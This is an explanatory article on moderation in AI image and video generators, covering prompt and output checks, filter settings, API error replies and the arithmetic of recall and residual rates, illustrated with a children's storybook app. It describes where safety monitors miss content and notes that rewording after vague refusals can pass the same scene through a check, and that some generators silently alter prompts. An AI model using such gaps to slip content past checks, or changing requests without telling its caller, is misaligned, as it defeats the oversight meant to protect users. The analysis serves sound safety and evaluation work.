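# Inappropriate content that remains in AI image and video generation despite built-in moderation

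## From a request to a finished picture

AI image and video generators turn a written description into a picture or a short clip. Most people use them through a generation service, where a company such as OpenAI runs the generator on its own computers. Applications send requests to the service over the internet through an API, a fixed format for communication between programs. Each service has a content policy, and software checks both the requests and the finished pictures against it. These checks catch most forbidden material, but a small share of violent, sexual, hateful or disturbing pictures still reaches users, and some of these come from requests that didn't ask for such content.

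Even a small share of inappropriate images matters because the volume is so large. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people make 4 billion images a week with its tools. If one in 100,000 were unfit to show, there would be 40,000 such images a week, scattered among far more pictures than any staff could look through. Some users try to get past the checks on purpose, but inappropriate images can also appear by accident.

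### The route of one request

Suppose a parent asks a storybook application for a bedtime story about a hedgehog who is afraid of thunder, with six illustrations. The parent never describes a picture. A language model writes the story, and then a prompt-writing module, also a language model, turns the story into six prompts. A prompt is the text description from which the generator makes a picture.

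*MM-StoryAgent* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a working pipeline of this sort for children's storybooks. One module removes whatever a picture cannot show, such as sounds and the characters' thoughts. A second language model lists the main characters and writes a short description of each, which then replaces the character's name. So a sentence like "Pip lay awake, listened to the storm and missed his mother" might become "a small brown hedgehog in a blue scarf, lying in bed, a dark window, lightning outside". The name is replaced because an image generator cannot work out what Pip looks like from his name alone, and repeating the same description in all six prompts helps the hedgehog look the same on every page. The generator also doesn't receive the rest of the story, even if the storm passes in the next sentence.

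Many services then rewrite the prompt again on their own side. ChatGPT has had a language model write the prompts for its image generator since at least 2023, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, and OpenAI's developer reference page *Images* lists an optional `revised_prompt` field that can come back with the finished picture. Services do this to improve the pictures. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade, 2026) tested a generator on prompts that imply more than they state, and counted how many of each prompt's requirements the picture met. The plain prompts scored 37.7%, and the same prompts rewritten by a large language model scored 50.8%. On prompts that only needed more detail, the gain was much smaller, from 69.3% to 72.1%. The text that reaches the storybook's image generator may therefore be two rewrites away from anything the parent typed.

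Before any drawing starts, the service runs an input check on the prompt and any uploaded pictures. The hedgehog prompts will almost certainly pass. If one did not, the application would get an error instead of a picture. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Image generation*, that error can include the stage at which the request was blocked and a coarse category such as violence, but not the scores behind the decision. The guide also warns developers not to resend a blocked request unchanged. The storybook application would then have to write a new prompt or leave the page without a picture.

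A prompt that passes goes to the generator's text encoder, which splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers for each one. These numbers steer the picture, and the rest of the generator never uses the words themselves. In a current model such as the one in the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), the encoder is a language model that can also read pictures, and the prompt can run to about a thousand tokens.

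Next the generator makes the picture, and the service runs an output check before anyone sees it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes this order for a large commercial service, with tests both before generation and on the finished image. If the picture passes, the service returns it to the application, which places it beside the text on page four.

### Two kinds of generator

Most image generators of the past few years use diffusion. In training, a computer adds varying amounts of random noise to real pictures, and a neural network learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts with noise that *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as having no data underneath it, and removes the noise step by step until a picture appears. This usually takes tens to hundreds of passes through the network, according to *Vision-centric generative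 AI models* (2026).

The version that Abdulrahman and colleagues set out is simple enough to write down. Call the clean picture x₀ and the noise ε, and let σ be the share of noise, from 0 to 1. The training mixture is

x = (1 − σ)x₀ + σε

and the network learns to predict ε − x₀, which is the direction from the picture towards the noise. At generation time the process starts at σ = 1, which is pure noise, and takes small steps the opposite way until σ reaches 0. The text encoder's numbers go into the prediction at every step, and that is how the prompt steers the result. (In practice x₀ is a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder turns the end result back into pixels.)

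Each attempt normally starts from fresh noise, so the same hedgehog prompt gives a different picture every time, and a prompt that gave a good picture yesterday can give a bad one today. The procedure also has no step for clarifying a confused prompt. It converts any text into numbers and then turns those numbers into a picture, even if the text makes little sense.

The other kind of generator sits inside a multimodal language model, which handles both text and images. In the purest design, the model produces a picture the way it produces a sentence, as a series of tokens, each predicted from the ones before. According to OpenAI, a square picture in its earlier models of this type took 272 image tokens at the lowest quality and 4,160 at high quality. *Omni-Diffusion-Distill* (2026) describes a family of mixed designs that write text token by token but make images by diffusion, either inside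 the same network or in a separate branch. HunyuanImage 3.0, which the Tencent Hunyuan Foundation Model Team described in its *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), uses the same network for both. It reasons about the request in text, rewrites the request, and then generates the picture. The finished picture stays in the context for whatever comes next.

OpenAI moved ChatGPT to a built-in image generator in March 2025, and its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as "embedded natively" in the model. Some details of how the generator works are guesswork. According to heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o*, OpenAI has called the model autoregressive, meaning that it predicts one token after another. The newsletter Interconnects guessed that a diffusion model finishes the image after this first pass.

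For an application like the storybook, the built-in design changes who writes the prompts. ChatGPT Images 2.0 can draw up to eight matching pictures in one pass, according to heise online's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web*, so it could plan and draw all six hedgehogs from a single request. Interconnects argued that having one model in control is easier to manage, because content violations had been hard to trace when one model rewrote the prompt and another generated the picture. That seems right, but using a separate generator leaves a written prompt that the application can store, inspect and apply rules to.

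### Three kinds of failure

A picture can break the service's content policy. If the generated storm scene showed the hedgehog torn open and bleeding, most services would treat it as gore, which the output check is meant to catch.

A picture can also be lawful and within the policy but wrong for its audience. For example, if a bedtime story for a four-year-old has a fox watching from the trees, the generator might draw a lifelike fox with wet, bared teeth, lit from below. That picture would be acceptable in a horror magazine but not in this story.

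The picture can also be incoherent, meaning it makes no sense or does not match its prompt. The hedgehog might have five legs, for example, or the bed might be outdoors. Abdulrahman and colleagues show generators taking a prompt too literally, for instance by drawing a sentence as lettering when the prompt implied a scene. Such errors are a nuisance for the parent but harm no one.

"Inappropriate content" covers policy violations and pictures unfit for the application's audience. It excludes pictures that are only incoherent, although the categories can overlap. For example, a hedgehog whose face melts into the pillow is a drawing error, but it may also frighten a small child enough to keep them awake.

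Service providers build moderation filters to catch violations of their policies. OpenAI's examples of category labels for blocked requests are "harassment", "self-harm", "sexual" and "violence". The same API serves horror-game studios and storybook publishers, so the policy has to leave room for both. Developers can choose between two filter settings. The default, `auto`, aims to limit some "potentially age-inappropriate content", and `low` filters less. Neither setting specifies an audience, so a developer cannot use them to ask for pictures fit for four-year-olds. The developer can put "a children's book drawing" into the prompt, as OpenAI's sample code does, but this influences the drawing without making the filter stricter.

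### Recall, precision and residual rate

Three easily confused numbers describe how well the checks work. The counts below are invented and cover 10,000 requests that passed the input check, each for one picture. "Inappropriate" here means that the picture broke the service's policy.

| | Output check blocks it | Output check passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate pictures | 40 | 10 | 50 |
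| Harmless pictures | 60 | 9,890 | 9,950 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of inappropriate items that a check catches, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are inappropriate, here 40 out of 100, or 40%. The other 60 flagged pictures were harmless, and refusing them is over-blocking. The residual rate is the share of requests in a stated set that end with inappropriate content on the user's screen after all checks, here 10 out of 10,000, or 0.1%.

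The residual rate depends on the set of requests used to measure it. With a single check, the rate equals the share of the generator's pictures that are inappropriate, multiplied by the share of those that the check misses. If the same system receives requests that produce ten times as many inappropriate pictures, the residual rate rises tenfold, to 1%, even though the check is as good as before. A figure like the 1.09% in OpenAI's system card, which comes from prompts designed to produce forbidden images, therefore can't be used as the rate in ordinary use.

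The definition of "inappropriate" changes these rates just as much. Suppose that 100 of the 9,890 harmless pictures that passed are like the fox, within policy but too frightening for a small child. Then 150 pictures were inappropriate for the storybook application, and the check caught 40 of them. Recall falls from 80% to 27% and the residual rate rises from 0.1% to 1.1%, although the filter and the pictures are the same.

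A book also has six illustrations, any of which could go wrong. If each picture failed independently at a residual rate of 0.1%, about one story in 167 would contain at least one bad illustration. The actual share of affected books is probably lower, because all six prompts repeat the same description of the hedgehog, and a description that causes trouble would spoil several pictures in the same book.

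### When no one reads the prompt

Someone who types a prompt into an image generator does a lot of informal moderation. They know what they meant, notice when the wording is unclear, and see the result first. If the picture is horrible, they close it and try again, and usually no one else sees it.

The storybook application has none of this. The parent sees the request and the finished book, but not the six prompts in between. If the application shows each page as soon as it is ready, the child may be the first person to see the picture.

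Software can take over part of the reading. In the pipeline that Xu and colleagues built, a second language model reviews each prompt and sends it back with comments if it does not meet the instructions. The process ends when the prompt passes or after three rounds, so a prompt that still fails in the third round can go through anyway. The instructions concern what a picture can show and whether the characters look consistent, so a prompt can meet them and still lead to the fox.

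The tests of that pipeline didn't measure whether the pictures were fit for children either, though what they did measure was sensible for a storytelling system. GPT-4 scored the stories on 100 topics for attractiveness, warmth and educational content, and another program scored how well each picture matched its prompt. Three human raters watched 20 of the videos, and their average score for the match between picture and story was 3.47 out of 5, against 2.77 for a simpler method without the prompt-writing steps.

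## How generation services check prompts and pictures

An application that shows generated pictures without human review depends heavily on the generation service's own checks. OpenAI described its checks in the September 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5. A language model can refuse a request before it reaches the image generator. A second model, which reads both text and pictures, then checks everything that goes into the generator and, later, the finished picture. OpenAI built these layers on the same foundations as those for Images 2.0. Its *Deployment safety* page also lists a card for Images 2.6, which the company released in November.

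### Before the request reaches the generator

Early image services relied on lists of banned words and refused any prompt that contained one. This check takes almost no time, but single words are a poor guide to what a picture will show. A list that includes "blood" blocks a prompt for a still life of blood oranges but allows a description of a massacre that doesn't use the word.

Small classifiers did better. A classifier learns from prompts that people have labelled, then scores each new prompt for categories such as violence or hate. The service refuses the prompt if a score is above some threshold. Because the classifier has learned from whole prompts, it can distinguish a prompt about blood oranges from one about a wound. But it only covers the categories in its training examples, so a company that changes its policy usually has to label new examples and train it again.

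In April, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) listed "safety classifiers" at this stage. By September, OpenAI was instead describing policy checks by a large language model. The April card does not give the size or type of the classifiers, so the change may be smaller than it sounds.

A company that uses a language model for moderation can put its policy in the model's instructions, so adding a rule may take only a new paragraph. The model can also take a whole sentence into account, so it is more likely to recognise a hedgehog waving a wooden sword at its own shadow as a game. But the check makes users wait longer. OpenAI's new Flare model can draw a low-quality picture in as little as six seconds, and a two-second check would add a third to that time.

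How much context a language model has at this point depends on how the application calls the service. OpenAI offers developers two routes. On the direct route, the application names an image model and sends it only a prompt and a few settings. A check on this route can't take into account that the picture is for a four-year-old unless the prompt mentions it. On the other route, the application sends its request to a general language model such as GPT-6 Astra, which can call the image generator as a tool. That language model may have the whole conversation, including the bedtime story if the application supplies it, and it can decline in words without calling the generator.

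Refusing a prompt before generation saves the compute needed to make the picture, but the service must decide without seeing what the prompt would produce.

### Text and uploaded pictures together

The next layer is a monitor that OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model. It can check both the prompt and any picture the user has uploaded, and the service blocks generation if either breaks the policy. A text check can't examine the picture. Suppose the parent uploads a photo for the application to redraw as a page of the story. The prompt may be just "make this a watercolour", so anything that breaks the policy would be in the photo. OpenAI (2025) listed turning one image into another among the new risks when it first built image generation into ChatGPT.

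The 2.5 card adds an analysis of the uploaded picture and the prompt together, since each can pass a separate test even when the combination is a problem. OpenAI added this to catch malicious edits, but an innocent user can run into the same problem. For example, someone making a birthday book might upload a photo of their grandmother asleep in her armchair and ask for white lilies and candles around her. The photo and the prompt are each harmless, but together they may produce a picture that looks like a wake. The combined analysis would probably let that picture pass because it would break no policy.

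OpenAI also changed its description of what the monitor has learned to reason about, from content policies in April to "prompt intent and content policies" in September. Intent matters because the same picture can be a medical diagram or gore, depending on why someone wants it. But the monitor can infer a purpose only from what it receives, so there may be little intent to find when an application's module writes the prompt. The parent wanted a soothing story, but the prompt describes only a hedgehog, a bed and a storm.

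### The finished picture

The same monitor then checks the final picture before the user sees it. Only this layer can catch something that nobody asked for. If the generator, starting from this particular noise, has drawn a wound in the hedgehog's side, no check of the storm prompt could reveal it.

The prompt can also reveal a problem that isn't visible in the picture. A picture of a man speaking at a lectern looks ordinary, but it is a deepfake if the prompt named a real politician and asked for a speech that never took place. An image check that doesn't recognise the face would find little to flag.

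OpenAI's tests of Images 2.0 in its standard mode give a rough idea of how much the layers overlap. Of 685 pictures that broke the policy, the prompt layer and the image layer both caught 469, the image layer alone caught another 129, and the prompt layer alone caught another 60. But OpenAI wrote the test prompts to provoke violations, so many of them contained something a text check could find. When a harmful picture comes from a harmless prompt, only the image layer can catch it.

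The output check can also miss inappropriate pictures, because it examines each one without information about the page where it will appear or the child who will look at it. It tests only for policy violations, so the lifelike fox with bared teeth would pass.

Companies sometimes add a specialised classifier alongside the general monitor. The *Sora 2 System Card* for OpenAI's video generator describes an output stage that combines a reasoning monitor with classifiers for child sexual abuse material. In November, OpenAI (2026) published a separate model card for an image classifier of this kind, which approved outside organisations can also use.

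Some checking happens after the user has seen the picture. OpenAI reports that it has expanded its offline monitoring, which can show the company where the live checks fail, though too late to protect the first viewer. Developers can help by attaching a stable code for each end user to their requests, which OpenAI's *Create image* reference page describes as a tool for safety monitoring and abuse detection. This suits users who type their own prompts, but in the storybook application the code would identify the parent even though the prompt-writing module wrote the text. If the module repeatedly wrote prompts that were blocked, many parents could end up with a record of blocked requests they hadn't written.

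### How strict the checks are elsewhere

Other commercial services use much the same sequence. According to *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026), software at the video company Runway scans the prompt and any uploaded picture or clip, generates the video, then scans the result and either blocks or shows it. This order doesn't work for live video, because the viewer sees the stream while the model is still generating it. Runway therefore sends frames to a fast check during the stream and stops the stream if a frame fails.

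The same problem exists in a milder form for still pictures. OpenAI lets a program request up to three unfinished versions of a picture to show the user while the generator works. The 2.5 card describes a check on the final image but does not mention the unfinished ones. The setting is off by default, and developers of children's applications have good reason to leave it off.

The services differ more in how much control they give the developer. OpenAI offers two settings, `auto` and `low`. Black Forest Labs, the company behind the FLUX image models, offers a numerical scale. According to its *Why is my prompt getting moderated?*, the `safety_tolerance` parameter runs from 0, the strictest, to 5, with a default of 2.

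Such a setting usually works by moving the threshold on a score. Suppose a check gives the toothy fox a score of 0.4 for frightening content, on a scale from 0 to 1. A service that blocks everything above 0.3 would withhold the fox, and one that blocks everything above 0.6 would show it. The stricter threshold blocks more bad pictures but also more harmless ones, so recall rises and precision usually falls. Neither company has published how its settings affect recall and precision.

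The position of the default matters more than the number of settings. OpenAI's default is its strictest setting, so a developer can only loosen the filter. At Black Forest Labs, a storybook publisher can tighten the filter by moving from the default of 2 down to 0, though neither company's setting specifies an audience.

Black Forest Labs tells developers to raise the number if the service flags content that is appropriate for their use. This is sensible for a horror studio but riskier for an automatic pipeline, because a developer tired of failed pages in the hedgehog book may loosen the setting for every page and every child.

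Policies also differ between services. Bria, which sells image generation to businesses, lists casino games and other gambling among the forbidden subjects on its *content moderation* page. The categories that OpenAI reports in its system cards do not include gambling. One service might therefore fully illustrate a story in which the hedgehog wins a pile of acorns at roulette, while another leaves out a picture.

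Some generators deal with a doubtful request by changing it. *A Safety Report*, an outside evaluation from January 2026, compared Google's Nano Banana Pro with Seedream 4.5, from the Chinese company ByteDance. It found that Google's model tended to alter prompts to make the pictures safer, which the report calls "implicit sanitization". Seedream either blocked a request or let it through, and the resulting pictures were often highly toxic or disturbing. The thinking mode of Images 2.0, which reasons before it draws, behaves more like Google's model, since OpenAI trained it to turn harmful requests into safe ones. An automated pipeline that uses such a model receives a picture that may not match its prompt, with no notice that anything has changed.

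### Withholding a picture or labelling it

OpenAI, Black Forest Labs, Bria and Runway all withhold a picture or clip that fails the output check. A service can instead return the result with a label and let the application decide whether to show it. OpenAI does this for text, where a developer can request moderation scores along with a generated answer. OpenAI warns that the model "still generates normally", so the application has to check the scores before it shows the answer.

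Labels are useful when an application's standards differ from the service's. A storybook application could reject any picture with a violence score above 0.1, while a war game on the same service could accept a score of 0.7. But if a careless developer ignores the labels, the program shows users every picture, whereas ignoring an error message usually only leaves a picture missing.

An application can get some of the same benefit by running a separate moderation tool on each prompt or picture and setting its own threshold. The results may differ from those of the generator's internal checks. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Discrepancy Between Moderation API and DALL-E 3 Content Violation*, a developer who made illustrations of expectant mothers and young children complained that the image generator refused content that OpenAI's moderation tool had marked as safe. OpenAI has since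 retired DALL·E 3, but two checks with different training and thresholds will always give different results for some prompts. The separate tool is therefore useful as an extra check, but it can't reliably predict what the generator will accept.

### What the calling program receives

ChatGPT users see a polite message when the service refuses to generate a picture. A program receives a status code and structured data instead, and must use them to determine how to handle the page that needed the picture.

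The forum post *API Issue* reproduces one such reply in full. A developer had asked for six pictures of a television exercise show, with the looser `low` setting, and received none. The reply had the status code 400, which on the web normally means a problem with the request. It gave the error type as `image_generation_user_error`, the code as `moderation_blocked`, the stage as "output" and the category as "sexual". It also included a request number to quote to OpenAI's support staff.

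The stage is probably the most useful of these. A block at the input stage means that the service rejected the prompt or an uploaded picture, and the same input would very likely fail again. "Output" means that the prompt passed but the service rejected the generated result. The error type is less helpful because it reads "user error" even when the output was blocked, so a program that reads only the type would try to correct a prompt that had already passed.

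The same developer reported that identical text produced a picture at once in ChatGPT, and others in the thread described similar experiences. They concluded that OpenAI moderates the API more strictly. That may be true, but a handful of attempts can't establish it. Each attempt gives a different picture, and ChatGPT's language model may rewrite the request before the generator receives it. A fair comparison would need many repeats of the same prompts in both ChatGPT and the API.

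The `revised_prompt` field used to show developers the rewritten prompt that the generator received, but OpenAI says its current image models do not return this field. If a picture fails at the output stage, the developer now sees only the prompt that the application sent.

Requests for several pictures add a further complication, because some of them may pass while others fail. The services report this in different ways.

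| Situation | What the program receives |
|---|---|
| *API Issue*: OpenAI blocks every picture | Error 400 with stage and category |
| *API Issue*: OpenAI drops part of a batch | A shorter list of pictures, with no reason |
| Bria: the program waits for one picture | Error 422 |
| Bria: the program waits for several | The pictures that passed, and a note of the blocked ones |
| Bria: the program collects the pictures later | An empty file in place of each blocked picture |
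| Black Forest Labs: the service flags the result | No picture, and no charge |

OpenAI accepts requests for up to ten pictures at a time. Its reference page lists every field that a response can contain, and no field gives the reason a picture is missing. A program can detect a missing picture by counting the results, but it cannot determine which moderation category was involved.

This is a minor nuisance if the batch holds four versions of the same page and the application needs only one, but it is worse if the batch holds all six pages. If the service drops the third picture and the program places the rest in order, each later picture appears one page early and the last page is blank.

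A short batch is also a sign that the remaining pictures may be inappropriate. As an invented example, suppose a quarter of the pictures from one unlucky prompt are inappropriate and the output check catches 80% of those. Out of 100 pictures, the check removes 20 of the 25 inappropriate ones. The user gets the other 80, of which 5, or about 6%, are inappropriate, which is some 60 times the residual rate of 0.1% in the earlier example. An application that knew why a picture was missing could discard the whole batch, or at least have someone look at it, instead of accepting the remaining pictures unchecked.

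Bria's empty files can also lead a program to treat a blocked picture as finished. When a program asks for pictures to collect later, it receives web addresses where they will appear. A blocked picture leaves a zero-byte file at its address, so a program that checks only that the address works and the file exists will miss the block.

When a program requests a picture through a language model, the reply may not contain one. OpenAI's Java sample code stops with an error if this happens, but its Python sample skips the step that saves the file. A developer who copies the Python sample could publish a book with a picture missing and find no record of the problem.

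### When a refusal gives no reason

Services sometimes refuse a request without giving a reason. The forum post *DALL-E API* shows an error from OpenAI's older image service with an empty message and an empty code, leaving only the status 400 and the type `image_generation_user_error`. The poster described many reports of this error from people whose prompts looked innocent.

For an automatic pipeline, such an error could mean at least four things:

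- The prompt asks for something that the policy forbids, and the module should write a different scene.
- The prompt is fine but the generator drew something bad, and another attempt might succeed.
- The check has refused a harmless prompt, and clearer wording might help.
- The request has a technical fault, and no change to the scene will make any difference.

A person reading the prompt would usually guess correctly what caused the problem. The prompt-writing module could make a similar guess, but it wrote the prompt and presumably detected nothing wrong with it. Naming a category helps only a little, because "violence" could refer to the lightning, the dark window or something that appeared only in the picture.

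Services have a reason to be vague about refusals, since a detailed explanation would also help people who want to get around the filter. But vagueness also causes problems in ordinary use. A module that receives only a failure notice will tend to change the wording and try again, and Black Forest Labs does not charge for failed attempts. If the scene itself is the problem, each new attempt is another chance for the check to miss it. The version that finally passes may be a safer scene, or the same scene in words the check did not recognise.

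## How much inappropriate content still gets through

OpenAI tests its image generators and their checks together by running a fixed set of difficult prompts through the whole system and counting the forbidden pictures that come out. In OpenAI's September test of Images 2.5, unsafe pictures would have reached the user on 1.09% of the prompts with the Sunburst model and 1.41% with Flare, compared with 1.64% for the older Images 2.0 on the same prompts.

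### How the test works

OpenAI wrote the prompts to provoke violations in every category it tracks. With Sunburst, 77.0% of them led to a safe picture, the checks blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced an unsafe picture that the checks didn't stop.

OpenAI warns that these numbers are "not representative of how often such prompts arise in production traffic". The everyday rate is probably much lower, but the test results can't be used to estimate it. The test also leaves out harmless requests like the storm prompt.

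For the same reason, the test can't measure over-blocking. A service that refused everything would get a perfect score because it would show no unsafe pictures. Some of the 21.9% may be over-blocking, because when a check stops a prompt before generation, there is no picture to judge, and the generator might have drawn something acceptable.

The ranking of the three models is uncertain because OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in how often they showed unsafe pictures, overall or in any category. It compared the models with McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts where two models had different outcomes.

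The violence and gore category shows why a large improvement can fail this test. The share of unsafe pictures shown fell from 1.93% with Images 2.0 to 0.64% with Sunburst. OpenAI does not state the number of prompts, but the percentages fit a set of 467, with nine unsafe pictures from the old model and three from the new one. Suppose both models showed unsafe pictures for the same two prompts. Then seven prompts failed only with the old model and one failed only with the new one. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% limit for significance.

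The other two outcomes did change significantly. The share of prompts that produced safe pictures rose from 75.2% with Images 2.0 to 77.0% with Sunburst and 79.4% with Flare, while the share blocked fell. The new generators may be better at avoiding forbidden material, or the checks may block fewer prompts that would have produced safe pictures.

### One overall rate hides the weak categories

The results vary a lot by category. The table below gives OpenAI's figures for Sunburst. The last column, calculated from those figures, shows the share of non-safe outcomes that the checks stopped. For example, the share for wrongdoing is 10.2 / (10.2 + 2.86), or 78%.

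| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 100% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 94% |
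| Other, such as religious figures | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 94% |
| Wrongdoing, violent or not | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95% |

Only about one in ten sexual prompts led to a safe picture, so users depend almost entirely on the checks, which stopped nearly all the unsafe ones. Most prompts about wrongdoing led to safe pictures, but the checks missed more than one in five of those that were unsafe.

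An overall rate averages these categories, so it depends on how many prompts of each kind the testers wrote. If half the prompts were sexual and half concerned wrongdoing, Sunburst's overall rate would be 1.69%. With the same generator and checks, the rate would be 0.75% if there were nine sexual prompts for every one about wrongdoing.

Some of these rows probably rest on very few pictures. The wrongdoing percentages fit a set of 245 prompts, with 25 blocks and seven unsafe pictures shown, so the true share stopped could be anywhere from about 60% to 91%. That is still clearly worse than for sexual content, where the percentages fit 172 blocks and one unsafe picture. The perfect score for extremism fits a set of only 39 prompts, which a system with a true failure rate of 7% could plausibly get through without a mistake.

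Averages can also hide differences within a category. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety and Transparency* that the main detection signal in OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse images caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. If one test image in ten came from the group with the lowest figure, and the classifier caught 88% of the rest, it would catch about 85% overall, which would not reveal the gap. Rodriguez and colleagues warn that if the test images resemble real cases, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. They also credit OpenAI for publishing the breakdown, since other makers of such classifiers do not publish model cards and may be doing no better.

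### Two rates for the same model

In April, OpenAI reported that unsafe pictures from Images 2.0 got past both layers of checks on 27 of 3,112 prompts, or 0.87%. In September, when the same model served as the baseline for Images 2.5, its rate was 1.64%, almost twice as high. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. Harder prompts, a stricter grader or a change in the checks could each account for it.

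Images 2.5 did at least as well as Images 2.0 on the same prompts. Its residual rate in September (1.09%) was higher than the Images 2.0 rate in April (0.87%), but those rates came from different tests, and residual rates can only be compared within the same test.

The April figures cover both how often the generator produced pictures that broke the policy and how often the checks missed them. OpenAI decided whether each picture broke the policy by the consensus of ten judgements from an automated grader. In standard mode, 22.0% of the pictures broke the policy and the checks missed 3.9% of those, so 0.87% of all pictures broke the policy and got through. In thinking mode, only 6.7% broke the policy, but the checks missed 12.5% of those, so the overall share was nearly the same, at 0.84%.

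The checks had a recall of 87.5% in thinking mode and 96.1% in standard mode, so thinking mode looks much worse if one compares only the checks. One likely reason for the gap is that thinking mode turns the more obvious requests into safe pictures, so the remaining violations are harder to recognise.

### The arithmetic for ordinary traffic

Suppose a service makes one million pictures from everyday requests, 1% of them are inappropriate before the output check, and the check wrongly blocks 1% of harmless pictures. These invented numbers show how much recall matters.

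| | Recall of 95% | Recall of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate pictures before the check | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Inappropriate pictures blocked | 9,500 | 8,000 |
| Inappropriate pictures shown | 500 | 2,000 |
| Harmless pictures blocked | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Residual rate | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| Precision | 49% | 45% |

A check with 80% recall lets through four times as many inappropriate pictures as one with 95% recall, because it misses 20% of them rather than 5%.

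In both columns, more than half of the blocked pictures are harmless, because even a 1% false-alarm rate blocks 9,900 of the 990,000 harmless pictures. If false alarms occurred at random, about 6% of the six-picture hedgehog books would lose at least one harmless illustration.

As a generator produces fewer inappropriate pictures, mistakes make up a larger share of what its filter blocks. If 0.1% of a million pictures were inappropriate, a filter that caught 95% of them would block 950 and let 50 through. If it also wrongly blocked 1% of the harmless pictures, that would add 9,990 more, so fewer than one block in eleven would be correct. A developer who looked through the blocked pictures would find mostly mistakes and might well loosen the filter, even though it was still stopping 95% of the inappropriate ones.

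For images that turn out inappropriate by accident, the 80% column is probably more accurate. In OpenAI's April test, the image layer alone caught 87.3% of violations in standard mode and 76.9% in thinking mode. The higher combined figures depend partly on the prompt layer, which can't catch accidents. The image-layer figures also come from deliberately difficult prompts, so they are at best a rough guide to accidents.

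### When two filters miss the same pictures

Adding a second filter that also catches 80% of inappropriate pictures would cut the share that gets through from 20% to 4% (20% of 20%), if its misses are independent of the first filter's. In the example above, the number shown would fall from 2,000 to 400.

But if both filters miss the same pictures, the number stays at 2,000. This can easily happen when the filters were trained on similar examples or follow similar policies. The lifelike fox with bared teeth would pass every filter that has no rule against frightening small children, however many were used.

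If the two filters wrongly block different harmless pictures, the number of harmless pictures lost could double to 19,800. In the worst case, the application would still show as many inappropriate pictures as with one filter.

In the April test, the image and prompt layers missed some of the same violations. Of the 685 violations in standard mode, the image layer missed 87 and the prompt layer missed 156. If these misses were unrelated, about 20 pictures would have passed both layers (87 × 156 / 685), but OpenAI counted 27. In thinking mode, the same calculation gives 56, and the actual number was 58.

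So the two layers worked almost independently, at least on these prompts. This advantage disappears with harmless prompts. If 10,000 inappropriate pictures all came from harmless prompts and the image layer caught 87.3%, users would see the other 1,270.

A developer adding a filter should therefore test it on pictures that the existing filter missed. A filter with 60% recall overall may be a better addition than one with 95% if it catches more of those pictures.

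### Auditing a small application

The publisher of the storybook application can't use any of these percentages, because its prompts are mostly innocent, its audience is four years old, and the fox counts as a failure. But it can measure its own residual rate with a few hours of human work.

The sample should be drawn at random from the pictures users saw after every check had run. Complaints are a poor substitute because many parents will close the book without complaining. Blocked pictures can be used to measure over-blocking, but not to find what the checks missed.

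It is better to take one picture from each of 300 books than all six from each of 50 books. Both samples contain 300 pictures, but the second gives less information because bad pictures tend to cluster in the same book.

People who know the child's age should then label each picture beside the page it illustrates. Two people can work separately and then discuss the pictures they disagree on, which will often be ones like the fox. They need separate labels for pictures that break the service's policy, are unfit for a small child, or are only incoherent, because one wounded hedgehog would be hard to notice in a total that also counted forty hedgehogs with five legs.

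Labellers also make mistakes, especially after an hour of looking at harmless pictures. To estimate how much they miss, the developer can mix in 20 pictures already known to be inappropriate. If the labellers find 18 of them, the developer should assume that they also missed roughly 10% of the inappropriate pictures that got past moderation.

Suppose that the labellers find nothing wrong with any of the 300 pictures. It's tempting to report a rate of zero, but a system with a low failure rate will often produce a clean sample by luck. If the true rate is p, the chance that all 300 pictures are fine is

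(1 − p)³⁰⁰

When p is 1%, this comes to about 5%. So a clean sample of 300 rules out rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence, but it can't rule out anything lower. A convenient shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of pictures in the sample:

| Pictures checked, with no failures | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 39 | about 7% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% |

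For a children's book, 1% is not very reassuring. At that rate, about one six-picture book in 17 would contain something inappropriate if failures were independent. To get the limit down to 0.1%, the labellers would have to look at 3,000 pictures. If two people each spent half a minute on every picture, that would take about 50 hours of work in total.

Even if the sample contains failures, the estimate is still rough. Three bad pictures out of 300 give a measured rate of 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. A developer who changed the prompt-writing module and saw the count fall from three to one would have very little evidence that the change helped.

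The same limits apply to each kind of scene. Perhaps only 40 of the 300 pictures show a storm, a predator or an injury, and these are the pages most likely to go wrong. Even if all 40 are fine, the failure rate on such pages could still be about 7%. The developer can sample extra pictures from these pages and report them separately. The overall rate should weight each group by its share of the pictures users see, or the extra pictures will make the rate look too high.

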